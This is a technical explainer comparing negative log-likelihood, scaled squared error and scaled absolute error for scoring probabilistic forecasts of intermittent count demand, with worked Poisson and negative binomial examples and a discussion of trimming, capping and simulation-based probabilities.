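# Scoring forecasts of counts: negative log-likelihood, scaled mean squared error and scaled mean absolute error compared

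## What is a probabilistic forecast of counts, and what is a score?

A count series is a sequence of non-negative whole numbers, one for each day, week or month, such as units of a product sold, spare parts ordered or cases of a disease reported. Businesses and public agencies forecast such series to plan, and afterwards they need a way to tell a good forecast from a bad one. Forecasters often use three measures for this. The negative log-likelihood depends on the probability the forecaster gave to the count that occurred. The scaled mean squared error and the scaled mean absolute error depend on the distance between that count and a single number, the point forecast. The three measures can rank the same forecasters differently, particularly when most counts are zero.

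Much of the research on count series comes from supply chains, where slow-selling products and spare parts are common. *Effective Bayesian Modeling of Groups of Related Count Time Series* (Chapados, 2014) describes a typical series as whole numbers with a large share of zeros, a skewed distribution with an occasional large value, and a history of perhaps 30 to 100 weeks or months. Although each history is short, there can be a great many series. A chain that sells 100,000 items in each of 1,000 stores has 100 million to forecast.

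For example, Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (2010), in *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items*, studied monthly demand for parts from a US car manufacturer, 2,509 of which had complete records for 51 months. Among parts with demand in at least two months, the average gap between months with demand was 4.8 months, and the average demand in those months was 2.1 units. Forecasters call such series intermittent, meaning that many of their periods are zero. The share of zeros varies widely. Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026), in *fable.intermittent*, a paper on a software package for forecasting these series, describe 5,000 series of monthly demand for Royal Air Force spare parts in which 90% of the values are zero. The share is 51% in 280 series of daily sales at Walmart and 22% in 3,000 car-part series.

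Intermittence also depends on the length of the period over which sales are counted. The same product can have high weekly counts, low daily counts and hourly counts that are mostly zero. Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating predictive count data distributions in retail sales forecasting*, points out that cheaper computing lets firms store data in increasingly fine detail, which lowers the counts in each series.

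Most classical forecasting methods rest on the normal distribution, which does little harm for fast-selling products but suits low counts poorly. The textbook chapter *Count data and intermittent demand* contrasts a product that sells 20 units a month with one that sells 0.2. If a forecaster gives each a normal distribution whose variance equals its mean, the chance of negative sales is about four in a million for the first product and about 33% for the second. The normal distribution is also continuous, so it gives no probability to sales of exactly zero, by far the most common outcome for the second product. And it is symmetric, whereas real demand for a slow-selling product is concentrated at zero and tapers off to the right.

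### Predictive distributions and point forecasts

A probabilistic forecast of a count is a predictive distribution, which gives a probability for each possible future value (0, 1, 2 and so on). These probabilities add up to one. A point forecast is a single number, which the forecaster can compute from the predictive distribution in several ways. The mean is the sum of each count multiplied by its probability. The median is the smallest count at which the running total of the probabilities reaches 0.5. Other quantiles use a different threshold, so the 95% quantile is the smallest count at which the running total reaches 0.95.

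For intermittent series, the median and mean differ. Once zero has a probability above one half, the median is 0 whatever the rest of the distribution looks like, but the mean is still above 0 and usually not a whole number. A request for "the forecast" is therefore ambiguous. Gneiting (2012) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that comparisons of point forecasts can mislead badly unless the forecaster knows in advance which feature of the distribution to report, or which error measure will apply.

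An experiment by Damato and colleagues illustrates both this and the problem with the normal distribution. Two of their eleven methods issue normal predictive distributions. On the Royal Air Force parts, one of these, MARWAL, did almost as well as the best method on a scaled squared error of the forecast mean, at 0.703 against 0.702 (lower is better). On a scaled absolute error of the forecast median, it scored 0.536, against 0.316 for the best methods. The likely reason is that the median of a normal distribution equals its mean, which for these parts is above zero, while nine in ten actual values are zero.

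A correct mean and median can still leave out information a planner needs. *Count data and intermittent demand* compares an item that sells one unit every 10 weeks with an item that sells ten units at once every 100 weeks. Both have a mean of 0.1 units a week and a median of 0, but a shop that wants to fill the next order from the shelf needs one unit of the first item and ten of the second. If sales are independent from week to week, the variances are 0.09 and 0.99, a difference that the mean and median don't show. Running out of stock and holding too much also rarely cost the same, so inventory decisions depend more on the upper tail of the distribution than on its centre.

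### The Poisson and the negative binomial

A forecaster with a short history can't estimate a separate probability for every count, and the usual way out is a formula with one or two parameters. The simplest is the Poisson distribution. With mean m, the probability of the count y is

P(Y = y) = m^y · e^(−m) / y!

where y! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to y, and 0! is 1. The formula is a natural starting point for retail, as *Scaling-aware rating of Poisson-limited demand forecasts* (2022) explains with the example of a supermarket that has more than 100 customers a day. Say there are 200 customers, and each independently buys one unit of an item with probability 0.0015. Average sales are 0.3 a day. The exact probability of selling nothing is 0.9985 multiplied by itself 200 times, or 0.7407, and the Poisson formula gives 0.7408.

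The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, m, but real demand often has a variance that differs from its mean. In the car-parts data of Snyder and colleagues, the variance was on average 2.3 times the mean. A variance larger than the mean is called overdispersion, and a Poisson distribution cannot represent it for any value of m.

The standard remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter, the size a:

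P(Y = y) = Γ(a + y) / (Γ(a) · y!) · (a / (a + m))^a · (m / (a + m))^y

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole n. The mean is still m, and the variance is m + m²/a. A small a means strong overdispersion. As a grows without limit, the extra term vanishes and the distribution turns into the Poisson. (Notation varies: Chapados writes α for the size, while Snyder and colleagues use a together with b = a/m.)

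This distribution can arise in two ways, and both make sense for demand. In the first, sales in each period are Poisson, but the rate varies from period to period, following a gamma distribution with mean m and variance m²/a. The total variance in the formula is then the average Poisson variance, m, plus the variance of the rate, m²/a. In the second, the number of purchases is Poisson, but each purchase can be for several units, with sizes that follow a logarithmic series distribution.

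The practical difference is at both ends of the distribution. The table compares a Poisson distribution with mean 0.5 and a negative binomial with the same mean and size 0.5, whose variance is 0.5 + 0.25/0.5 = 1.

| Count | Poisson (m = 0.5) | Negative binomial (m = 0.5, a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.177 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
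| 5 or more | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

The negative binomial gives zero a higher probability and one a lower probability, and it makes a count of five or more nearly 60 times as likely. This last row of the table matters most when deciding how much stock to hold. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, note that forecasters generally consider the negative binomial the better choice for intermittent demand because it gives more realistic probabilities to sudden spikes.

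Some series need more than this. Chapados adds an extra probability of zero to the negative binomial to allow for periods when an item was out of stock. The mean can also change over time. In one family of models that Snyder and colleagues tested, the mean for each period is a weighted average of the previous mean and the previous count. This method, called exponential smoothing, lowers the forecast during a run of zeros and raises it after a sale.

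### Fitting data, test data and moving start dates

A model can match the past closely and still forecast badly, so forecasters split each series in two. They estimate the model's parameters on the earlier part, called the in-sample or fitting data, and judge its forecasts on the later part, called the out-of-sample or test data. Snyder and colleagues fitted their models to the first 45 months of each car-part series and kept the last 6 for testing. The forecast horizon is the number of periods from the last observation the forecaster has to the period forecast. Forecasts usually get worse as the horizon grows, so models should be compared at the same horizon.

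With a single split, an outlier or a sudden change of level in the test data may make a poor model look better than a good one. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, describes the usual precaution of repeating the test from a moving start date. Take a series of 25 observations and a horizon of up to three periods. The forecaster fits the model to observations 1 to 15 and forecasts 16, 17 and 18, then refits it to observations 1 to 16 and forecasts 17, 18 and 19, and continues until the last forecast covers 23, 24 and 25. This gives eight forecasts at each horizon instead of one. The fitting data can grow with each step, as here, or keep a constant length by dropping the oldest observation each time.

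Chapados used this kind of procedure. For 66 weeks of sales of a bug spray at a US retailer, the first fit used 53 weeks, and each later fit added one more. The published results are averages over all these rounds, for horizons of 1 to 12 periods. Damato and colleagues used only two rounds on the Royal Air Force parts. They fitted to 60 months and tested on the next 12, then fitted to 72 months and tested on the final 12. The number of test points per series can therefore be small even with rolling tests.

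### Scores and proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a function S(P, y) that assigns a number to a predictive distribution P and the observed count y. A forecaster's score on a series is the average of that number over the test points. In this report, a lower score is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) treats a score as a reward to maximise, while most recent work, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), treats it as a penalty to minimise. Changing the sign converts one convention into the other.

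Not every scoring rule is safe to use, since some of them reward a forecaster for reporting something other than what the forecaster believes. A proper scoring rule is one that doesn't. Formally, S is proper if, whenever the counts really follow a distribution Q,

expected S(Q, Y) ≤ expected S(P, Y) for every alternative forecast P.

It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P equals Q, so any departure from the truth worsens the score on average.

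A yes-or-no forecast shows the difference. Suppose a forecaster believes that an item will sell tomorrow with probability 0.2, and has to report a probability p. Let x be 1 if the item sells and 0 if it does not. Under the penalty (p − x)², known as the Brier score, an honest report of 0.2 has an expected penalty of 0.2 · 0.8² + 0.8 · 0.2² = 0.16, and a report of 0 has an expected penalty of 0.2. The Brier score is strictly proper, and a little algebra confirms that the honest report has a lower expected penalty here than any other report. Under the penalty |p − x|, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.2 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.32, and a report of 0 still has 0.2. The forecaster now does best by reporting 0, so this penalty is not proper.

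The guarantee holds only on average. In any one period, a bad forecast can score better than the true distribution by luck, so the score on a test set is reliable only if the set has enough points for the luck to average out.

Chapados reports three measures for every forecasting method:

- The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the count that occurred, averaged over the test periods.
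- The scaled mean squared error (scaled MSE) is the average squared difference between the count and the point forecast, divided by the variance of the fitting data.
- The scaled mean absolute error (scaled MAE) is the average absolute difference between the count and the point forecast, divided by the average absolute distance of the fitting data from their own mean.

### Two forecasters and one slow item

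To compare the three measures by hand, we can use an item whose demand in each period is Poisson with mean 0.3, independent of every other period. The probability of no demand is about 0.741, of one unit 0.222 and of two units 0.033, which leaves about 0.004 for three or more.

Two forecasters predict this item. One knows the process and reports this distribution, with a mean of 0.3 and a median of 0. The other assigns probability 1 to a count of 0 and probability 0 to every other count, so the mean and median are both 0. Snyder and colleagues included this second forecast, the zero forecast, among the methods they tested on car parts. We will score both forecasts with each of the three measures.

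## How does the negative log-likelihood score a count forecast?

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) turns the probability of the observed count into a penalty. A probability of 0.5 scores −ln 0.5 = 0.69, a probability of 0.05 scores 3.00, a probability of 1 scores 0, and the score grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. For n test periods with forecasts P₁ to Pₙ and counts y₁ to yₙ,

NLL = −(1/n) · [ln P₁(y₁) + ln P₂(y₂) + … + ln Pₙ(yₙ)]

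The score is measured in nats. Some authors use base-2 logarithms, which give it in bits (one nat is 1.44 bits). The score also has several names. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) lists "ignorance" and "predictive deviance", and Snyder and colleagues call their version the prediction likelihood score. RDocumentation's *scoring*, the manual page for a function in an R package for count series, calls it the logarithmic score and averages it over periods as above.

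For a Poisson forecast with mean m, the score of a count y is

m − y · ln m + ln y!

For a negative binomial forecast with mean m and size a, it is

a · ln(1 + m/a) + y · ln(1 + a/m) + ln Γ(a) + ln y! − ln Γ(a + y)

*Weighted-Average Least Squares for Negative Binomial Regression* (Huynh, 2024) uses the negative binomial formula with one size parameter for all observations and a separate mean for each.

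If a Poisson forecast has the same mean m in every test period, its average NLL is m − ȳ · ln m plus a term that doesn't depend on m, where ȳ is the average count in the test data. This is lowest when m equals ȳ. The difference in NLL between two constant Poisson forecasts therefore depends only on their means and the average count, not on how the sales are distributed across the periods.

Demand for the slow item is Poisson with mean 0.3. A forecaster who knows this distribution scores 0.30 in a period with no sales, 1.50 when one unit sells, 3.40 for two units and 5.70 for three. Weighting these scores by how often they occur gives an expected NLL of about 0.69 nats per period. The zero forecast scores a perfect 0 until the first sale, which makes its NLL infinite regardless of how well it does afterward.

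Without the logarithm, a forecast's score would be the probability it gave to the observed count. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this rule, the linear score, is not proper. On the slow item, the zero forecast would score better on average than the true distribution, 0.74 against 0.60.

### Single periods and whole test stretches

People use the NLL in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can average the scores of all forecasts made at a fixed horizon, such as three months ahead, or they can score the probability the model assigned to the whole sequence of test counts.

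The probability of a whole run of counts is always the probability of the first count, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Snyder and colleagues build their score from this product. They estimate the model's parameters once, on the fitting data, but update the mean after each test month, so every factor comes from a forecast one month ahead. The negative logarithm of the product, divided by the number of months, is the average NLL at a horizon of one month. It doesn't measure how well the model predicted the sixth test month using only the fitting data. Gneiting and Raftery describe a variant, due to the statistician Philip Dawid, that also re-estimates the parameters at every step.

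The joint and fixed-horizon versions differ when successive counts are related. Suppose a spare part is equally likely to be obsolete, and never sell, or live, and sell one unit each month with probability 0.6. As forecast today, the probability of no sale is 0.7 in each of the next two months. If neither month has a sale, the fixed-horizon NLL averages −ln 0.7 = 0.36 per month. But the probability that both months are empty is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.4² = 0.58, not 0.7² = 0.49, because an empty first month makes it more likely that the part is obsolete. The joint NLL is therefore −ln 0.58 = 0.54, or 0.27 per month. It is lower because the joint version credits the forecast for learning from the first month, which the fixed-horizon version cannot do.

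Jewson (2018), in *Use of the likelihood for measuring the skill of probabilistic forecasts*, states that the joint likelihood and the average of single-period scores rank forecasts identically if the forecast errors are uncorrelated over time. They may rank forecasts differently if the errors are correlated and the likelihood accounts for this. Jewson also notes a possible argument against ignoring the correlation: forecasts with correlated errors then receive more credit than they deserve.

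The better version depends on the decision. A shop that can reorder every week cares about one-step forecasts. A shop whose supplier takes three months to deliver needs to know total demand over those months, which single-month distributions don't determine. In the example, multiplying the monthly probabilities would put the chance of selling nothing in two months at 0.49 instead of 0.58. For this reason, Snyder and colleagues also score the predictive distribution of total demand over the lead time, the wait between ordering stock and receiving it.

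Most software also uses the joint likelihood to fit these models. Several of the methods that Damato and colleagues compare set their parameters by minimising the NLL of the fitting data. Jewson considers this an advantage because the forecaster then fits and judges the model by the same standard.

### Why the true distribution has the lowest expected score

Suppose the counts follow a distribution Q, which gives the count y the probability q(y), and a forecaster reports a distribution P with probabilities p(y). The expected score weights the score of each count by how often that count occurs:

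expected NLL = −Σ q(y) · ln p(y)

Adding and subtracting Σ q(y) · ln q(y) splits this into two parts:

expected NLL = [−Σ q(y) · ln q(y)] + [Σ q(y) · ln(q(y)/p(y))]

The first part is the entropy of Q, written H(Q). It is the expected score for reporting the true distribution, and it depends only on how unpredictable the counts are. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, from Q to P, written D(Q‖P). It is the extra penalty for reporting P when Q is true.

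The NLL is strictly proper if this penalty is positive for every P other than Q. The proof needs one fact about logarithms: ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only at x = 1. Setting x = p(y)/q(y) and summing over the counts that can occur,

−D(Q‖P) = Σ q(y) · ln(p(y)/q(y)) ≤ Σ q(y) · (p(y)/q(y) − 1) = Σ p(y) − Σ q(y) ≤ 0

The last step holds because the q(y) add up to 1 over these counts and the p(y) add up to at most 1. So the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if p(y) = q(y) for every count.

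For the slow item, the entropy is the 0.69 nats found above. This agrees with the bounds for small means in *Sharp Bounds on the Entropy of the Poisson Law and Related Quantities* (Adell, Lekuona and Yu, 2010), which put the entropy between 0.6911 and 0.6924. The divergence of the zero forecast is infinite, as it is for any forecast that assigns zero probability to a count that can happen.

Less extreme errors have finite penalties. If demand is Poisson with mean m and the forecast is Poisson with mean f, the divergence is m · ln(m/f) + f − m. With a true mean of 0.3, a forecast mean of 0.5 adds 0.05 nats per period to the expected score, and a forecast mean of 0.1 adds 0.13. Squared error would penalise both equally on average, since each is wrong by 0.2. The NLL penalises the low forecast more because it assigns too little probability to ordinary sales. A forecast mean of 0.01 adds 0.73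 nats, which more than doubles the expected score.

Unlike other strictly proper scores, the NLL depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the count that occurred, a property called locality. If five units sell and the forecast gave five a probability of 0.1, the score is 2.30 whether the remaining 0.9 was on four and six units or on zero and fifty. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) notes the same property for forecasts of the number of earthquakes in a region. When there are more than two possible outcomes, every proper score that uses only the probability of the observed outcome is essentially a logarithm. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a paper on a contest to forecast deaths in armed conflict, credits this result to the statistician Robert Winkler.

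Forecasters disagree about whether locality is desirable. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, defends it, arguing that other scores can rank a forecast higher even though it gave a lower probability to what happened, because of the probabilities it gave to things that didn't happen. Gneiting and Raftery report the opposite view among atmospheric scientists, who want a score to give some credit for probability placed close to the outcome. The second view has some appeal for stock control, since a shop that prepared for six sales is in a much better position to meet five than one that prepared for none. The contest on armed conflict used both kinds of score, with the logarithmic one as a secondary measure.

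### Two forecasts with the same mean and median

Unlike the two scaled errors, the NLL can separate two forecasts that have the same mean and median. Kolassa's (2016) conference slides, *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, include a pair that illustrates this well, a Poisson distribution with mean 0.4 and a negative binomial distribution with mean 0.4 and size 0.2. Both have a median of 0, but the Poisson has a variance of 0.4 and the negative binomial has a variance of 1.2. The probability of selling more than three units is 0.00078 under the Poisson and 0.026 under the negative binomial, which is 34 times as high.

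| Count | Poisson probability | Negative binomial probability | Poisson score (nats) | Negative binomial score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.670 | 0.803 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.107 | 1.32 | 2.23 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.043 | 2.93 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 0.0072 | 0.0209 | 4.94 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 0.0112 | 7.24 | 4.50 |
| 6 | 0.000004 | 0.0036 | 12.48 | 5.62 |

If demand follows the negative binomial, the expected NLL is 0.77 nats per period for the negative binomial forecast and 0.99 for the Poisson. The first value is the entropy, so the Poisson's divergence is the difference, about 0.22 nats per period.

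The negative binomial forecast scores slightly better than the other forecast in the 80% of periods with no sales, and worse when one or two units sell. Nearly three-quarters of its 0.22-nat advantage comes from counts above three, which occur in only about one period in 38. A short test may therefore contain almost none of the evidence that distinguishes the two forecasts.

The NLL also penalizes a forecast for including a heavy tail when demand doesn't have one. If demand is really Poisson, the expected scores are 0.82 for the Poisson forecast and 0.95 for the negative binomial, so a forecaster can't improve the NLL just by adding a heavy tail to every forecast. This penalty of 0.13 is smaller than the 0.22 for leaving out a heavy tail that exists, because the divergence isn't symmetric.

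### What a difference in nats means

A single NLL is hard to interpret, but the difference between two forecasts' NLLs on the same data can be read as a probability ratio. If forecast A scores d nats lower than forecast B, then A gave the observed counts e^d times the probability that B did, as *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) explains. When d is an average over periods, e^d is the geometric mean of the per-period ratios. Du gives the same relation in bits, where a difference of one bit means twice the probability.

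For Kolassa's pair, d is 0.22 and e^d is 1.24, so if the negative binomial is true, it gives the observed counts about 24% more probability per period than the Poisson does. Over twelve independent periods, the expected difference adds up to 2.6 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 14. When both models are fully specified in advance, this ratio is the Bayes factor, the number by which a Bayesian multiplies the odds of one model against the other after seeing the data. Gneiting and Raftery trace the connection to the statistician I. J. Good, who called the logarithm of the Bayes factor the weight of evidence.

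The same number can also be read as the rate of return for a gambler who bets against a bookmaker. The bookmaker offers fair odds based on the Poisson forecast, and the gambler spreads all available money over the possible counts in proportion to their negative binomial probabilities. Each period multiplies the gambler's money by the negative binomial probability of the count that occurs, divided by its Poisson probability. This ratio is 1.20 for no sales, 0.40 for one sale and almost 950 for six. If the negative binomial is true, the long-run growth rate is 0.22 nats, or 24% per period. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) describes a game of this type between two players, in which the one whose forecasts have the smaller divergence from the truth can expect to grow richer.

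The difference between two forecasts' average NLLs on the same test periods estimates the difference between their divergences from the true distribution Q, because the entropy is the same for both forecasts and cancels in the subtraction. This comparison doesn't require knowing Q, but calculating either divergence itself would, and real data don't reveal Q.

### Why larger counts give higher scores

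The entropy doesn't cancel when scores are compared between different series, and it rises with the size of the counts. Adell and colleagues show that the entropy of a Poisson distribution with a large mean m is close to ½ · ln(2πe · m), with a correction of about −1/(12m). The table compares this approximation with exact values.

| Mean | Expected NLL of a perfect forecast (nats) | ½ · ln(2πe · mean) |
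|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 2.56 | 2.57 |
| 20 | 2.91 | 2.92 |
| 100 | 3.72 | 3.72 |

Once the mean of a Poisson distribution is above about 1, multiplying it by ten adds roughly 1.15 nats to the entropy, because the probability is spread over more counts. With a mean of 20, even the most likely count has a probability of only 0.09. Entropy rises faster for overdispersed series. If the size parameter of a negative binomial stays fixed while the mean grows, the entropy eventually rises by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in the mean.

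The level of the NLL therefore does not show which of two series a forecaster predicted better. For a product with Poisson demand averaging 20 units a month, a perfect forecast has an expected NLL of 2.91. For one with Poisson demand averaging 0.2 units a month, a Poisson forecast with three times the correct mean has an expected NLL of only 0.72. The same problem arises when a firm compares weekly with monthly forecasts of one product, since the monthly counts are larger.

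The NLL isn't measured in units of demand, so dividing it by a variance, as analysts do with squared errors, doesn't make series comparable. Suppose a product sells only in boxes of twelve. One analyst records 0, 12 or 24 units and another records 0, 1 or 2 boxes. Their forecasts give the same probabilities to the same events, so their NLLs are identical. But the variance in units is 144 times the variance in boxes, so dividing by it would make the first analyst's score 144 times smaller than the second's. Dividing by the variance also wouldn't put fast and slow products on a common scale. The perfect forecasts for means of 0.2 and 20 would score 2.7 and 0.15 after the division, so slow products would then look far harder to forecast than fast ones.

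Dividing by the NLL of a reference model is better, but still unsatisfactory. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, require the expected score to be positive before they form such ratios. They exclude the logarithmic score because it can be negative with continuous data, where a density can exceed 1. Counts avoid this problem, since a probability can't exceed 1, but the ratio still depends on the entropy. An improvement of 0.22 nats is a 22% reduction when the reference NLL is 0.99 and a 7% reduction when it is 3.13, although the probability of the observed counts rises by the same factor. Corani and colleagues also object that ratios combine the scores nonlinearly, so they don't estimate expected scores and are reliable only with long test sets.

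Subtraction avoids these problems. Pohle and colleagues allow differences in the logarithmic score for the same purpose, and Snyder and colleagues use one in their study of car parts. Their reference is a static Poisson model, whose mean is the average of the fitting data and never changes. For each series they report

100 · (ln L(model) − ln L(reference))

where L is the joint likelihood of the test counts. A value of 10 means that the model gave those counts e^0.1, or about 1.11, times the likelihood that the static Poisson did. The expected value of the difference contains two divergences and no entropy, so a series with large counts no longer starts with a higher score. The choice of reference still matters, since a poor one makes every model look good.

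Subtraction doesn't remove every effect of size, however. If demand is Poisson and a Poisson forecast has a mean 10% too high, the extra penalty is 0.0047 nats multiplied by the true mean, or 0.09 nats for the product that sells 20 a month and 0.0009 for the one that sells 0.2. The penalty for the same percentage error is a hundred times as large for the faster-selling product because each month of its sales provides far more evidence about the mean.

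## When does the negative log-likelihood mislead?

The true distribution has the lowest expected NLL, but in practice we can only average the NLL over a test set. That set may cover only six or twelve periods, and a single unusual count can outweigh all the others.

### One surprise can decide the average

Suppose three forecasters each expect a part to sell 1 unit a month. One issues a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, another a Poisson distribution, and the third a negative binomial with size 0.5. The table gives each forecast's score in nats for different numbers of units sold.

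| Units sold | Normal | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 61.4 | 21.0 | 7.2 |
| 24 | 265.4 | 55.8 | 12.4 |
| 48 | 1,105.4 | 141.7 | 22.5 |

The forecasts score almost the same when three units sell. When 24 units sell, the negative log-likelihood is about 265 nats for the normal forecast, 56 for the Poisson and 12 for the negative binomial.

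The scores differ because the forecasts' probabilities fall at different rates away from the mean. The normal score contains half the squared distance from the mean, here 23²/2 = 264.5, so doubling a large count roughly quadruples the penalty. The Poisson score contains ln y!, which grows slightly faster than y. Going from 24 units to 25 adds 3.2 nats, and going from 48 to 49 adds 3.9. Under the negative binomial, each further unit is about two-thirds as likely as the one before, so the penalty rises by a nearly constant 0.4 nats or so per unit. The negative binomial forecast also has a larger variance than the other two, 3 instead of 1, but that explains only part of the gap, because a normal forecast with a variance of 3 would still score 90 nats.

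One such month can determine which forecaster wins. If demand is otherwise Poisson with mean 1, the Poisson forecast beats the negative binomial by 0.18 nats a month on average. In the month with 24 units, the Poisson forecast loses by 43 nats, which would take about 240 ordinary months, or 20 years, to make up.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. The Poisson forecaster gave 24 units a probability of about 6 in 10²⁵, and that outcome occurred. If the Poisson and the negative binomial are the only two candidates, that month is overwhelming evidence for the negative binomial, and the NLL measures that evidence. The NLL also penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. When the outcome is normally distributed, a forecast with half the true standard deviation adds 0.81 nats to the expected score, while one with double adds 0.32. A forecast with a quarter of the true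 standard deviation adds 6.1 nats, and one with four times adds 0.92. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) show the same asymmetry by simulation in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*. They suggest that this asymmetry may suit forecasts of hospital bed needs, where planners would rather be too cautious than too confident.

On the other hand, the 24 might be a typing error, in which case the score penalizes the forecaster for a clerk's mistake. Even if the figure is right, a history of 50 months is too short to show whether the probability of 24 units is one in a million or one in 10²⁵, and no shop would stock the part differently in the two cases. It seems fair to penalize the Poisson forecaster for leaving out large orders, but most of the difference between 56 and 265 nats comes from the choice of formula, and the data provided almost no evidence for that choice.

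Held and Meyer (2018), who review methods for judging epidemic forecasts in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, recommend calculating several scores because of problems like this. Forecasters can also protect themselves by issuing a distribution with a heavier tail, but this worsens their score by the 0.18 nats a month given above if demand turns out to be Poisson.

Removing outliers from the fitting data can worsen a forecast's NLL by making its variance too small. Snyder and colleagues compare two normal forecasts with the same mean but different variances, as might happen if only one forecaster removes outliers before estimating the variance. If the variances are 1 and 4, the narrower forecast has the lower NLL only when the mean squared error on the test data is below 1.85. With a forecast mean of 1 or less, a single month of 24 units in a six-month test raises that error to at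 least 88.

### Trimming and capping

Analysts often remove extreme scores. Snyder and colleagues scored their forecasts of total demand over the lead time for 1,046 car parts. To keep a few parts from distorting the result, they averaged the scores with a 2% trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values.

Trimming makes the average steadier, but the score is no longer proper. For example, if an item sells one unit in 1% of periods and nothing in the rest, a forecaster who reports these probabilities scores 0.01 nats in an empty period and 4.6 when the item sells. The zero forecast scores 0 and infinity. If an analyst drops the worst 2% of scores from a long test, this removes every period with a sale, and the zero forecast has the better average, 0 against 0.01.

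Dropping whole series, as Snyder and colleagues did, carries a similar risk. A method that fails badly on ten parts out of a thousand can look as good as one that never does. If the analyst trims each method separately, the averages may not even cover the same parts. For lead-time demand, the extreme totals are also the ones that cause stockouts. A safer practice is to publish the full average next to the trimmed one and list the series responsible for the difference. An analyst who finds a recording error can remove that period for every method.

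A cap limits each penalty without removing it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set a cap of 10 nats in its influenza forecasting contests. A contest to predict county case counts of West Nile virus, described in *Evaluation of an open forecasting challenge*, used the same cap to avoid infinite scores. With this cap, the zero forecast has an expected score of 2.6 nats on the item with Poisson demand with mean 0.3, compared with 0.69 for the true distribution.

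Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the capped score isn't proper either. A forecaster who thinks an outcome has a probability below about 0.00012 can expect a better score by reporting zero for it and moving that probability elsewhere. The gain is tiny, at most 0.00005 nats for any one outcome. A bigger problem is that the cap erases differences between bad forecasts. In the month with 24 units, the normal, the Poisson and the negative binomial would all score 10.

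### Counts missing from simulated samples

Many models don't give a formula for the predictive distribution, so forecasters simulate the future thousands of times and estimate each count's probability as the share of simulations in which it appears. Held and Meyer warn that a count that never appears in the simulations then has a probability of zero, which makes the NLL infinite if that count occurs.

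Even a perfect model can get an infinite score when its probabilities are estimated from simulations. If demand is Poisson with mean 0.3, the probability of selling four units is 0.00025, and there is a 78% chance that 1,000 simulations from the true distribution don't include a four. The estimated probability of four is then zero, so the score is infinite if four units sell. This rarely matters for one item, since sales of four or more occur about once in 3,800 periods. But a shop with 5,000 such items would expect one or two per period, and a single infinite score makes the whole average infinite.

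More simulations help, but only up to a point. With 100,000, fours are almost certain to appear, but sixes are still missing 93% of the time. Snyder and colleagues used 100,000 simulations for their lead-time distributions, which may explain some of the extreme scores they trimmed. The smallest nonzero probability in such a sample is one in 100,000, which gives a score of 11.5 nats. An outcome that never appears in the sample gets a probability of zero and an infinite score.

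The best fix, if the model allows it, is to average probabilities instead of counting simulated outcomes. inlabru's *Proper posterior prediction scores*, a tutorial for a Bayesian modelling package, does this for a Poisson model with an uncertain rate. The software draws 2,000 possible rates, calculates the Poisson probability of the observed count under each, and takes the logarithm of the average. Every count then has a positive probability. The averaging must come before the logarithm. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 and two units sell, the logarithm of the average probability gives the correct score of 3.2 nats, whereas averaging the two logarithms gives 4.0. The method needs the model's internal distributions, so a firm that buys its forecasts as a file of simulated values can't use it.

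Without that access, there are several ways to fill the gaps:

- **Smoothing.** The forecaster adds a small amount to the tally of every count. With 1,000 simulations and half an observation added to each count from 0 to 50, an unseen count scores 7.6 nats. The true distribution would score 8.3 for a four, so this is reasonable there, but a fifty also scores 7.6. The added observations also take probability from zero and cost about 0.02 nats in each empty period.
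- **Mixing in a broad distribution.** The forecaster gives the simulations a weight of 99% and a wide distribution 1%. This never costs more than 0.01 nats in any period. If the wide distribution is the negative binomial with mean 1 and size 0.5, an unseen four scores 8.1 nats and an unseen 24 scores 17. But these penalties depend on the weight. At 0.1% instead of 1%, each would be 2.3 nats higher.
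- **Fitting a parametric form.** The forecaster replaces the simulations with, for example, a negative binomial that has the same mean and variance. This gives sensible tails when demand has roughly that shape. It does badly if a product sells in boxes of twelve, with one box sold in 10% of periods and none in the rest. The fitted negative binomial spreads probability over 1 to 11 units, which never sell, and the expected score rises from 0.33 to 0.83 nats.

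Mixing a broad distribution into the forecast is usually the least harmful of these remedies, because it can worsen the score by no more than a known amount. The forecaster should do the mixing rather than the judge. If a judge mixes the same distribution into everyone's forecast, entrants can score better by removing some probability from the tails beforehand, so the score is again improper.

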